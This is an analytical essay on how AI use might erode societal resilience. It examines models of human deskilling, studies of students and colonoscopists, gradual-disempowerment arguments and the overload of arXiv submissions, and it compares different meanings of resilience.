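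With γ = 1, halving a small z would roughly halve both gains and losses, and neither would overtake the other. If the other parameters stay the same, capacity settles at 0.96 without AI, 0.80 at a = 0.5 and 0.25 at full use. The fall to 0.25 would be serious but gradual, and capacity would return to 0.96 once people stopped using AI.

Whether AI use leads to a decline or a collapse depends on an exponent that nobody has measured. Battu's reasons for thinking it is above 1 are plausible, especially for skills people learn from colleagues, but less convincing for skills a person can relearn alone from a textbook. Battu describes the numbers as illustrations and doesn't calibrate them to data.

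### Obsolete routines and late repairs

Capacity matters most when circumstances change. Battu pictures ways of working as a landscape in which each valley is an established routine. People leave a valley by experimenting until they get over the ridge, at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where B increases with the height of the ridge.

The fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 cuts the rate of escape by 76% if B is 4 and by 94% if B is 8. A firm could therefore perform well in its old routine and be almost unable to leave it once it became obsolete. In the ecologists' sense, the loss of adaptive capacity has made the routine more resilient.

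The model also produces hysteresis. Suppose people start with a capacity of 0.95, use AI as much as possible (a = 1) for some time, and then either stop completely or halve their use.

| Time at full AI use | Capacity at the end | Where it goes if they stop | Where it goes if they halve their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With Battu's numbers, stopping AI use entirely will restore people's capacity unless it has fallen below 0.05, a loss of about 95%, which is a demanding condition for permanent harm. Halving AI use may be more realistic, but it stops working much sooner, once capacity falls below 0.29. Below the threshold for the chosen policy, recovery requires either retraining that raises capacity above the threshold or a change, such as better mentoring, that lowers the threshold.

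Everything so far assumes that AI replaces exploration. The results reverse if α is negative, for example because a program makes people compare several hypotheses before it recommends one. With α = −0.2, AI use of 0.5 raises exploration to 0.95. The high state rises to 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the return rate increases to 3.65.

Battu doesn't expect people to choose the right amount of AI on their own, because they get the immediate benefit while others share the loss of capacity. With the paper's invented benefit curve, society does best when the level of AI use, a, is about 0.47, but individual users do best at full use, well past the point of collapse.

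### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their model has two variables: H, people's capability without AI, and D, the share of tasks they delegate to it. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with Battu's, the equations are

dH/dt = λ(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

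dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn at rate λ from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The small number ε lets them start learning again even when they have no capability left. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate.

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states, one in which people keep full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they delegate everything and have no capability left. Unlike Battu's model, this one has two stable states without increasing returns. If D were fixed, capability would settle at a single level. The second stable state comes from a loop in which less capable people delegate more, so they practise less and lose more capability.

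Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI outages, and repeated this 50 times for each value of K. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It then fell steeply:

| AI capability, K | Average human capability, H |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The model's critical threshold is about 0.85. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predator populations. In the model, better AI destabilises the system.

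### What the threshold of 0.85 depends on

Without randomness, the state of full capability stays stable until K reaches 1. The threshold is lower in Park and colleagues' simulations, which they attribute to noise pushing people out of the good basin before it disappears.

Noise may be only part of the explanation, because the simulated people's starting values also favor dependence. They start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. In the baseline settings, g and δ are equal, so delegation grows whenever H is less than K + D. If K is 0.85, people who delegate 10% of their tasks need a capability above 0.95 to stop delegation from growing. But under the first equation, capability can't rise much above 0.93 at that level of delegation. According to these equations, they would become dependent even without noise.

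The simulations also include outages and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, so the equations don't match them exactly. But in the paper's supplement, a group that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks stays near full capability for every K below 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on how capable people are, and how much they delegate, when the better AI arrives, and not every society would collapse at that level of AI capability.

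To relate K to real AI systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on four professional and academic tests by that of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and stronger models would be closer to the maximum of 1. But test scores measure what people could delegate to AI, which can be much more than they do delegate. For example, a doctor may work with an AI that passes medical exams and still examine every patient.

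The claim that lost capability is irreversible is weaker than it looks. The supplement estimates that people who have lost all capability would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to return to a capability of 0.5, and the paper describes recovery as taking centuries. The estimate assumes that learning continues at its very slow initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as capability returns. With the baseline values λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the equation gives about 92 units, and the paper's sensitivity analysis reports a recovery time of 77.8. Losing capability takes about as long. At full delegation, with β = 0.03, capability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in 98 units.

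In this model, people stay dependent only because they keep delegating, and they would recover if AI disappeared. In Battu's model, people below the threshold would keep losing capacity even after AI disappeared.

Park and colleagues also tested policies at K = 0.9. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, capability ended at 0.305 instead of 0.159. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct, but people would still have lost more than half of their initial 0.8. Requiring 40% raised the final figure to 0.528. The model assumes that practice maintains skill, so the simulations aren't evidence that it does. They could help a government decide how much practice to require, if the parameters were right.

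### Experiments on students

One of the paper's forgetting rates comes from a field experiment in a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics, with nearly a thousand students. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 or GPT Tutor, a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

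During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exams, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the textbook group averaged 0.321 out of 1 in the exams. The chatbot group scored 0.054 less, and the GPT Tutor group scored 0.004 less, which is not a detectable difference.

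The chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time. Its mistakes in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems, so they probably copied the answers without learning the method. The students also didn't think they had learned less, which matters for adaptive capacity because people are unlikely to correct a loss they haven't noticed.

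Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found these effects after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In their first experiment, adults worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 available. Everyone then worked on three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

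That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI could help weak participants pass this test. They therefore ran a second experiment, with a final sample of 585, that tested everyone before AI was available. The gap shrank: the AI group solved 71% of problems and the group without AI solved 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so something else about them could explain part of this difference.

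These results fit Battu's view that the effect of AI depends on how people use it. They don't support the more hopeful case in which α is negative, because hints and GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm without making people better at working alone.

The evidence over longer periods is less direct. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and reported that students spent less time studying maths problems and learned less. It did not randomly assign students to groups, and relied on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and how closely students were supervised.

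### Experienced doctors

The students were still learning the material, so they may have failed to gain a skill instead of losing one. A better test of erosion is whether experts get worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on randomly chosen days.

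In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients during the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compares two periods, so choosing days at random doesn't make it a randomised test of skill loss. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed between the periods, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out every other cause. *Augmentation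 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in this study.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, counting patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

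| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

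This counts against the idea that a few months of AI use does permanent damage to this skill. It doesn't refute either model, since both allow recovery from a small loss. The trial also didn't measure the Norwegian doctors' unaided work during the period with AI, so they may have had no loss to recover from.

### From a test score to a forgetting rate

Park and colleagues turn each finding into a forgetting rate with the formula

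β = −ln(1 − loss)/time

For the Turkish students, a loss of 17% over four sessions gives −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. For the Polish doctors, a relative loss of 21% over 12 weeks gives 0.020 per week. The same calculation gives 0.010 per month for people who navigate by GPS and 0.002 per month for airline pilots.

Because each rate comes from a single observation, the model is certain to reproduce it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the value of the comparison is that one structure covers all four fields. But some of the observations don't measure what the formula requires. The students' 17% was the average gap between two groups in exams that each covered a different topic, not a decline that built up over four sessions. If the gap was about the same in every session, the formula should use one session instead of four, and the rate would be 0.19. For the pilots, the researchers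 treat the 38% who failed a test as a 38% loss of capability, although a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little.

The students took each exam right after practising, so the experiment measured neither recovery nor persistence. Yet the paper also describes the students who got hints as fully recovered and the others as having persistent deficits, and treats this as preliminary support for a threshold.

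The paper's main statistical test uses scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. Average mathematics scores in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues use the spread of smartphones and mobile internet, which rose from under 5% to 90%, as a proxy for delegation. The scores are weak evidence about chatbots, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Of the 28-point decline, 17 points came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

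The model explains 92% of the variation in the seven average scores, while a logistic curve with the same number of parameters explains 88%. The model is better by 1.7 on AIC, a standard measure for comparing models. By the usual conversion, that makes the logistic curve 43% as well supported as the model, so seven points are too few to show which is better.

A second analysis covers 102 scores from 15 countries. The model explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. Exponential and straight-line models explain slightly more but need 16 and 30 parameters, so they do worse on a measure that penalises complexity. This result is more impressive than the first and suggests that scores fell more where internet use was higher, though other changes in those countries could have produced the same pattern.

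Neither analysis tests the threshold. Both use only the first equation and substitute internet use for D. K and the loop that creates two stable states appear only in the second equation, so the first could fit school scores well even if no threshold exists. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its thresholds, and that the threshold should be treated as a hypothesis.

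### What an experiment would have to show

Evidence that people perform worse after using AI would support the least controversial part of both models. To support the claim that there is a threshold, an experiment would have to find that a small difference in past AI use leads to a large and lasting difference in outcome.

Battu proposes an experiment in which participants reach the same level of AI use by different paths. In the earlier example, one group uses AI fully for four units of time and another for six. When they stop, their capacities are 0.10 and 0.02, so both would do very badly on an unfamiliar task. If there is a threshold between those values, the first group gradually recovers and the second keeps getting worse. If both recover, the loss was reversible over that range. Researchers would have to wait long enough to tell a slow recovery from a failure to recover.

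Giving some members of the second group intensive retraining would test the explanation further. According to Battu's model, those lifted above the threshold should keep improving after the retraining ends. If they slip back, something else is keeping their capacity low.

The same experiment could help decide between the models. If a group got worse after giving up AI completely, that would support Battu's increasing returns and contradict Park and colleagues' equations. If people recovered whenever they had to work alone but became dependent again once they could use AI, that would better fit the loop between capability and delegation.

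The Norwegian trial came closest to this design, with measurements before, during and after AI use. But it tested only one familiar task and didn't vary how long the doctors used AI. It also couldn't show what happens to a hospital, which can replace a doctor who has lost a skill with one who still has it. Replacement fails only if most doctors lose the skill at the same time or new ones never learn it, so researchers would need to follow training programmes as well as individual doctors.

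## What follows when the conception is changed

The capability models have equations, so anyone can check which assumptions produce the collapse. The broader erosion arguments don't, but we can still test them by changing the meaning of one word. One such argument, in terms close to Kasirzadeh's own wording, is that AI harms weaken a social system until a modest shock causes unrecoverable collapse. The meaning of "weaken" determines how many of the claim's four parts still hold: the weakening, the modest shock, the collapse and the failure to recover.

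### If weakening means slower recovery

On this reading, the claim needs only two premises, that shocks keep coming and that AI slows the repairs. Both could easily be true. Unrepaired damage would then accumulate until it levels off, as in the repeated-shock formula.

The rest of the claim doesn't follow. In a linear system, a shock does the same damage whatever state the system is in when it arrives. A shock that puts a healthy institution 2% below normal would put one that is already 30% below normal at 32% below. Earlier damage therefore can't make a later shock trigger a collapse, and if the shocks stop, the institution recovers.

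Real institutions have limits. A hospital with patients in the corridors may stop working altogether if a few more arrive. Such a limit is a threshold, so someone who raises it as an objection has switched to the ecological meaning of resilience.

This version is the easiest to refute. Researchers could compare how long offices that adopted AI early and similar offices that adopted it late take to recover from outages of similar size. If the early adopters recover just as fast, AI hasn't slowed recovery. If they recover more slowly, the remedy is more repair capacity or fewer shocks.

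### If weakening means a smaller basin

Now a modest shock can cause a collapse, but the claim needs five premises:

1. The system has a second, bad stable state.
2. A slow variable determines how far away the threshold is.
3. AI moves that variable in the wrong direction, and people don't move it back.
4. The threshold comes close enough for a modest shock to cross it.
5. After the collapse, nobody can both restore the old conditions and give the system the extra push it needs.

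If someone gives each of the five premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This isn't an estimate of the risk, because the 70% is invented and a society could reach the same end by another route. But a person who finds every step fairly likely may still have to think the whole sequence unlikely.

Neither a calm decade nor a collapse after an enormous shock would settle the question, so the third premise is probably the best one to test first. If the number of experienced judges holds steady in the courts that use the most AI, one proposed mechanism is wrong, whether or not a threshold exists. If the number is falling, the remedy is to replace the judges who have been lost or build a reserve before the next shock, because repairs are harder afterwards.

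### If the damage never heals

Irreversible collapse doesn't always require a second stable state. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) asks whether slow pressures could bring down science as a social institution, and borrows models from ecology and mechanical engineering. The engineering model describes a bridge that carries a normal load for decades while cracks spread inside it.

Let ω be the share of the bridge's load-bearing material that has been lost, from 0 to 1. The load σ then rests on what remains, so the stress on the remaining material is σ/(1 − ω). Damage grows with that stress:

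dω/dt = C(σ/(1 − ω))^ν

The constants C and ν depend on the material. With ν = 3, the equation gives this history for a bridge that starts undamaged:

| Share of the bridge's life that has passed | Material lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 100% | All of it |

The load never changes. This suits the accumulative hypothesis quite well, because long hidden damage ends in sudden failure under an ordinary load. (A real bridge would break before the end of the table, when the stress exceeded the strength of its material.)

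But the model defines damage as something that can only grow, so it assumes that the failure is irreversible instead of explaining why. Unlike steel, a court can replace what it loses by recruiting new judges. Sobkowicz recognises this difference and turns to ecology for models in which a system can recover.

Adding repair to the equation changes the result. Let c stand for Cσ³, the rate at which damage starts in an intact structure, and let people repair damage at the rate ρω:

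dω/dt = c/(1 − ω)³ − ρω

If ρ is 20 times c, damage settles at 6%, and the structure recovers from any loss that leaves the damage below 55%. If repair is half as fast, so that ρ is 10 times c, damage settles at 18% and the threshold drops to 32%, which shrinks the margin between them from 49 percentage points to 14. If ρ falls below about 9.5 times c, damage has no stable level, and the structure eventually fails under its normal load.

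When people repair the bridge, it becomes a system with a basin, meaning a range of conditions from which it can recover. Whether AI irreversibly damages an institution then depends on how much repair people still do, which researchers can investigate.

The accumulative hypothesis also needs a rule for combining different harms. Sobkowicz gives two: add the losses, or multiply the remaining strengths. If four parts of an institution have each lost 25% of their strength, adding the losses leaves nothing, while multiplying the remaining strengths leaves 0.75⁴, or 32%. When each loss is only 1%, the two rules give almost the same answer, so early data couldn't show which one applies. Sobkowicz doesn't choose between them for science, and Kasirzadeh gives no rule for society.

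### If weakening means losing the ability to steer or rebuild

In one hypothetical region, the court collapses under its backlog, but the judicial council has arbitration panels working within a year. In another, the court decides cases quickly with software that the council has no right to alter, and none of the remaining judges could manage without it.

If the harm is a loss of adaptive and transformative capacity, the second region is worse off, although nothing there has collapsed. Collapse is therefore not necessary for this kind of harm, and the first region shows that it isn't sufficient either. The claim also no longer depends on a modest shock, because the second region's loss may become apparent only when parliament changes the law and nobody can change the software.

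This reading supports the fifth premise of the basin version, though it doesn't predict a collapse. A court that has crossed a threshold stays collapsed if the people who could have rebuilt it have lost the skill, money or authority to do so. Kasirzadeh's full conclusion therefore needs two conceptions of resilience, ecological resilience to explain the collapse and adaptive or transformative capacity to explain why it is "unrecoverable". Each needs its own evidence. Someone could reasonably believe that AI might tip a country's courts into collapse and also that the country would build new ones.

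If officials regularly overrule, alter or abandon AI systems that work badly, that would be evidence against a loss of this capacity. Researchers could measure the time from the discovery of a fault to its correction. The remedies for such a loss are practice, legal authority and contracts that people can leave.

### If some breakdowns are renewals

The adaptive cycle adds the questions of what comes after a breakdown and at what scale it happens. Suppose AI summaries take away so many readers that 20 of a country's 40 local newspapers close, and over the next five years their former journalists start 15 new ones. Counting only the closures gives a loss of half, while counting the newspapers open after the five years gives a loss of one in eight, and neither count measures how good the new papers are.

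We can't use the cycle to predict whether renewal will happen, so anyone who claims that collapse would be permanent needs to give a separate reason why renewal would fail. The table compares the four readings.

| Meaning of "weaken" | Premises needed | Does unrecoverable collapse follow? | What would count against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower recovery | Shocks keep coming; AI slows repair | No; damage levels off and heals if the shocks stop | Recovery times don't lengthen as AI use rises | Faster repair; fewer shocks |
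| Smaller basin | A bad stable state; a slow variable that AI moves | Collapse does; "unrecoverable" also requires that nobody can reverse it | The slow variable holds steady, or the system returns when conditions do | Reserves; repair of the slow variable before a shock |
| Less ability to steer or rebuild | AI takes away skills, authority or time | No, but it could make a collapse permanent | People still correct or drop failing AI systems | Practice; authority; small trials |
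| Late phase of an adaptive cycle | Tight links; no outside help | Only if renewal fails | Failures stay local and new institutions form | Looser links; protection for the larger system |

### A bad state that people can't leave

Gradual disempowerment gives different results, because its end state might be more resilient than today's states on the first two meanings of the word.

The institution model can describe the danger if x stands for people's influence over the economy and the state:

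dx/dt = r x (x − a)(1 − x)

Earlier, a was always between 0 and 1. If a is instead −0.2, the factor (x − a) is positive for every possible x, so influence recovers from any low level above zero. With r = 1, it rises from 0.05 to 0.9 in about ten years. This resembles the past that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the worst regimes eventually fell.

If AI raises *a* to 0.6, the bad state becomes stable: a population with an influence of 0.05 falls towards zero, and would recover only if something pushed its influence above 0.6. If *a* reaches 1, even full influence is no longer stable, so people lose it without any large shock. Nobody has measured *a* for a real country, and influence may not work like this. But in the model, the argument holds only if AI removes whatever used to make the bad state unstable.

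Ordinary economic figures wouldn't show the change. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, Kulveit and colleagues report. Suppose that share falls to 35% while the economy triples in size. People then spend 50% more than before, but their share of the spending that steers the economy has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss like this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a rich economy.

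If workers and companies expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it. Some of the skills a country would need to reverse the automation could therefore disappear before it is finished.

The argument would be weaker if a country reversed a profitable use of AI because voters disliked it, after companies had come to depend on it. Evidence that people keep their influence when their share of income falls, perhaps because voting and protest still work, would also weaken the argument. A fast recovery from power cuts would not count for or against it.

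The remedy is nearly the opposite of the one for a shrinking basin. Making an automated state more robust could lock people into it, so the priority is to preserve ways out. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures to slow the process but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### Too many papers for arXiv

The current case of arXiv shows how much the choice of meaning matters. arXiv is a free website where researchers post preprints, which are papers that journals have not yet reviewed. Volunteer moderators check submissions and reject those that don't meet its standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second about two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost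 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" until arXiv has improved its moderation tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

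There is no sign yet that the cap has reduced the total, since October would have brought about 41,500 papers at the average growth rate of the previous two years. But the October figure doesn't prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. October also has an extra day, and papers per day rose by only about 1%.

The cap may never reduce submissions much, because it limits papers per submitter, not the number of submitters. telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that a paper mill, a business that mass-produces worthless papers, can do the same.

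The growth in submissions may harm arXiv's ability to check papers properly and promptly. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, saying that a small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and that good papers can wait "for days or weeks" as a result. More submissions are not harmful in themselves. AI makes some parts of research faster, and Boboris lists this among the causes of the growth.

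So the "of what" is prompt and competent checking, and the "to what" is a rising flow of papers. Sobkowicz uses an ecologist's distinction between a pulse, which hits and stops, a press, which arrives and stays level, and a ramp, which keeps rising. arXiv faces a ramp, and its recovery is hard to observe because the pressure never stops.

#### As a slower return to normal

Suppose the moderators can check 42,500 papers a month, an invented figure, and a holiday leaves 3,000 papers waiting. At September's rate of submission, the moderators have 2,137 checks a month to spare, and they clear the backlog in about six weeks. At October's rate they have only 348 to spare, and clearing it takes more than eight months. A 4% rise in submissions therefore makes the recovery take six times as long.

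If submissions passed 42,500, the queue would grow every month. That would be serious but reversible, because the queue would start to shrink as soon as submissions fell below 42,500 again. On this reading, any measure that restores spare capacity is enough, whether a cap, more moderators or faster software.

#### As a shrinking basin

A second stable state would require a feedback loop. For example, overworked moderators might resign, which would leave more work for the others. Bad papers would get through more often, which would encourage people to send more of them. Good researchers would then post their work elsewhere, and few of them would volunteer to moderate a site they no longer used. In that case, the slow variable is experts' willingness to volunteer, and a decline in it would not show up in the record number of submissions.

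No published account of the cap reports that moderators are leaving, so this is only a possibility. If the loop exists, the case for acting early is much stronger, because protecting the volunteers with a cap now would take far less effort than recruiting new ones to a failing site. If it doesn't, waiting a few months for better tools would do little lasting harm.

#### As a test of adaptation

arXiv has certainly been changing its rules. Gault lists three earlier changes in less than a year. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, though according to Avasthi authors can still post them after peer review. In January 2026, it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one instead of relying on a university email address. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

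arXiv made four changes in about a year, which suggests that the people who run it notice problems and act on them, but doesn't show that the changes work. Submissions kept rising after each of the first three, although their quality might have been worse without the changes. An organisation can complete the loop of assessing, responding and measuring many times and still fall behind.

#### How to tell the readings apart

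Each reading of resilience implies a different outcome if submissions to arXiv fall, for example to 30,000 a month next year. If arXiv's problem is slow recovery, delays should disappear within a few months. If it has crossed a threshold, checking should stay slow and unreliable, because the volunteers and the good authors have left. If the problem is a failure to adapt, delays may disappear but return with the next surge in submissions, unless arXiv has built better ways of handling it.

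It also matters how many repositories are under strain. If only arXiv were struggling, researchers could move to another preprint server. But Boboris writes that open access repositories "across the board" are receiving more papers per author. The servers that might take over from arXiv may therefore have the same problem, and a local failure could then become a general one.

### From one website to science as a whole

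Sobkowicz wrote shortly before arXiv announced its cap, and he discusses science well beyond preprints. He argues that record numbers of papers and researchers can hide a slow decline in what they produce. His evidence includes a study reporting that the average paper's tendency to push its field in a new direction fell by about 90% between 1945 and 2010, although other researchers dispute how the study measured this. A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries found that trust in scientists is still moderately high, which is evidence against a decline.

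He lists several ways science could fail, such as losing talented people, public trust or control over the quality of its own work. arXiv's overload falls under the last of these. A diagram shows how each failure could make others worse. A second stable state would depend on how strong these effects are, but the diagram gives only their direction.

Sobkowicz also denies that "the collapse of science" has a single meaning. Someone who wants new medicines would worry most about fewer discoveries, and someone who fears dangerous research about weaker controls. This is Carpenter's "of what" again, and it affects what people should measure. One of Sobkowicz's proposed indicators is the share of papers that check or correct earlier results. Suppose 1,000 papers out of 20,000 do so, or 5%. If AI doubles the total and the number of checks stays the same, the share falls to 2.5%. That fall is a real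 loss if people rely on the claims in the extra papers, but it means little if nobody reads them.

He says the data are too fragmentary to decide whether science is robust or close to a tipping point. This conclusion is more careful than his talk of creep and corrosion might lead a reader to expect.

### When the remedies conflict

Avasthi thinks the cap protects the wrong thing. She argues that it keeps "the old system intact", because it limits the science people can share to fit the hours volunteers can give. She would rather change how checking works. Papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of what AI tools did would go through quickly, while papers that readers must take entirely on trust would wait. Software would check whether the statistics match the data. People could also share small results, such as a single figure or a failed experiment, which arXiv's standards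 discourage.

In Walker's terms, the cap is adaptation. Avasthi's proposal is close to transformation, because the finished paper would no longer be the basic unit and people would no longer read every submission. Her objection about whom the cap burdens is a good one. The cap applies to everyone, although Dietterich blames a few authors, and rejected papers count towards the limit. A laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to hold one back.

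Her alternative depends on an untested claim that convincing records are much harder to fake at scale than papers. That may be true of instrument readings today, but AI agents can already produce code and version histories, and a proof in pure mathematics may have no data behind it. The two approaches can also work together for a while, since arXiv says it wants the cap to allow time for better tools to be built. They would conflict if the cap worked so well that nobody saw a need to build those tools. Avasthi notes that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap.

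Efficiency and redundancy conflict in a similar way. If software did most of the checking, arXiv could handle a surge of papers in hours. But moderators who seldom judged papers might get worse at it, as people do in the capability models, and the software would miss the same kinds of problems in every paper. Keeping many volunteers practiced would take time even in ordinary months and would help mainly when the software failed.

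The monitoring bodies in Kasirzadeh's proposed network would have to decide what to record, so the network may not be as neutral between the meanings of resilience as it seems. A body that tracked only how fast services recover could approve software that a body counting experienced staff would want to stop.

In the institution model, suppose an institution has r = 1 and a = 0.6, and can afford one of three improvements. Software that replaces spare staff would raise r to 3 but also raise a to 0.7. A permanent reserve of staff would lower a to 0.3. A team that redesigns procedures would change nothing at first but lower a by 0.05 each year.

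| Choice | Return rate now | Largest survivable loss now | Largest survivable loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Software | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reserve of staff | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Redesign team | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The numbers are invented so that each choice is best in one column. A manager who reports recovery times will buy the software, even though it makes the institution easier to destroy. Someone who expects a severe shock next year should pay for the reserve. The redesign team is best in the long run, provided no severe shock comes first.

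### Would a combined definition avoid the choice?

One reply is that all this comes from splitting up a concept whose parts belong together. People want their institutions to recover quickly, survive large shocks and change when they have to. Sobkowicz defines the resilience of science in a similarly broad way, as the capacity to absorb disturbance while keeping its essential function and identity, and to reorganise when necessary. He also cites Schweitzer and others, who measure the resilience of social organisations as a combination of robustness and adaptivity.

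This view has considerable merit because the three properties affect one another, and an official who looked after only one would do a bad job. A combined measure also loses little information when the properties rise and fall together, as basin size and return rate did in the yeast under a single stress.

But whoever sets the weights in a combined score still chooses between the software, the reserve and the redesign team. If the three columns count equally, the reserve wins with 0.70. If the return rate gets 80% of the weight and the other columns 10% each, the software wins with 0.78. If the last column gets 80% instead, the redesign team wins with 0.72, just ahead of the reserve. Adding a yearly rate to a share of lost function is dubious in any case. An alternative is to require a minimum in every column. Only the reserve passes a minimum of 0.5, but the result then depends on where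 the minimum is set.

A combined definition causes more problems in an argument than in a budget. Someone could find that judges are learning less from one another, correctly call this a loss of resilience, and conclude that a modest shock is now more likely to make the courts collapse. This conclusion follows only if less learning has also brought the courts closer to the threshold for collapse, and using the same word for both makes it easy to miss that nobody has shown this.

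Weights also cannot settle the tension between keeping an identity and reorganising. If arXiv stopped having people check papers and became an archive of small, machine-checked results, Avasthi might call that successful reorganisation, while a volunteer moderator might say that arXiv no longer existed.

Sobkowicz's method offers a reasonable compromise. He uses the broad definition to state his concern, but proposes to measure new discoveries, checking, trust and the supply of researchers separately. Governments could likewise keep "societal resilience" as the name of a goal and separately report recovery times, survivable shocks and the ability to change. A minister could still say that AI had made the courts more resilient, but would have to say so if only the recovery times had improved.
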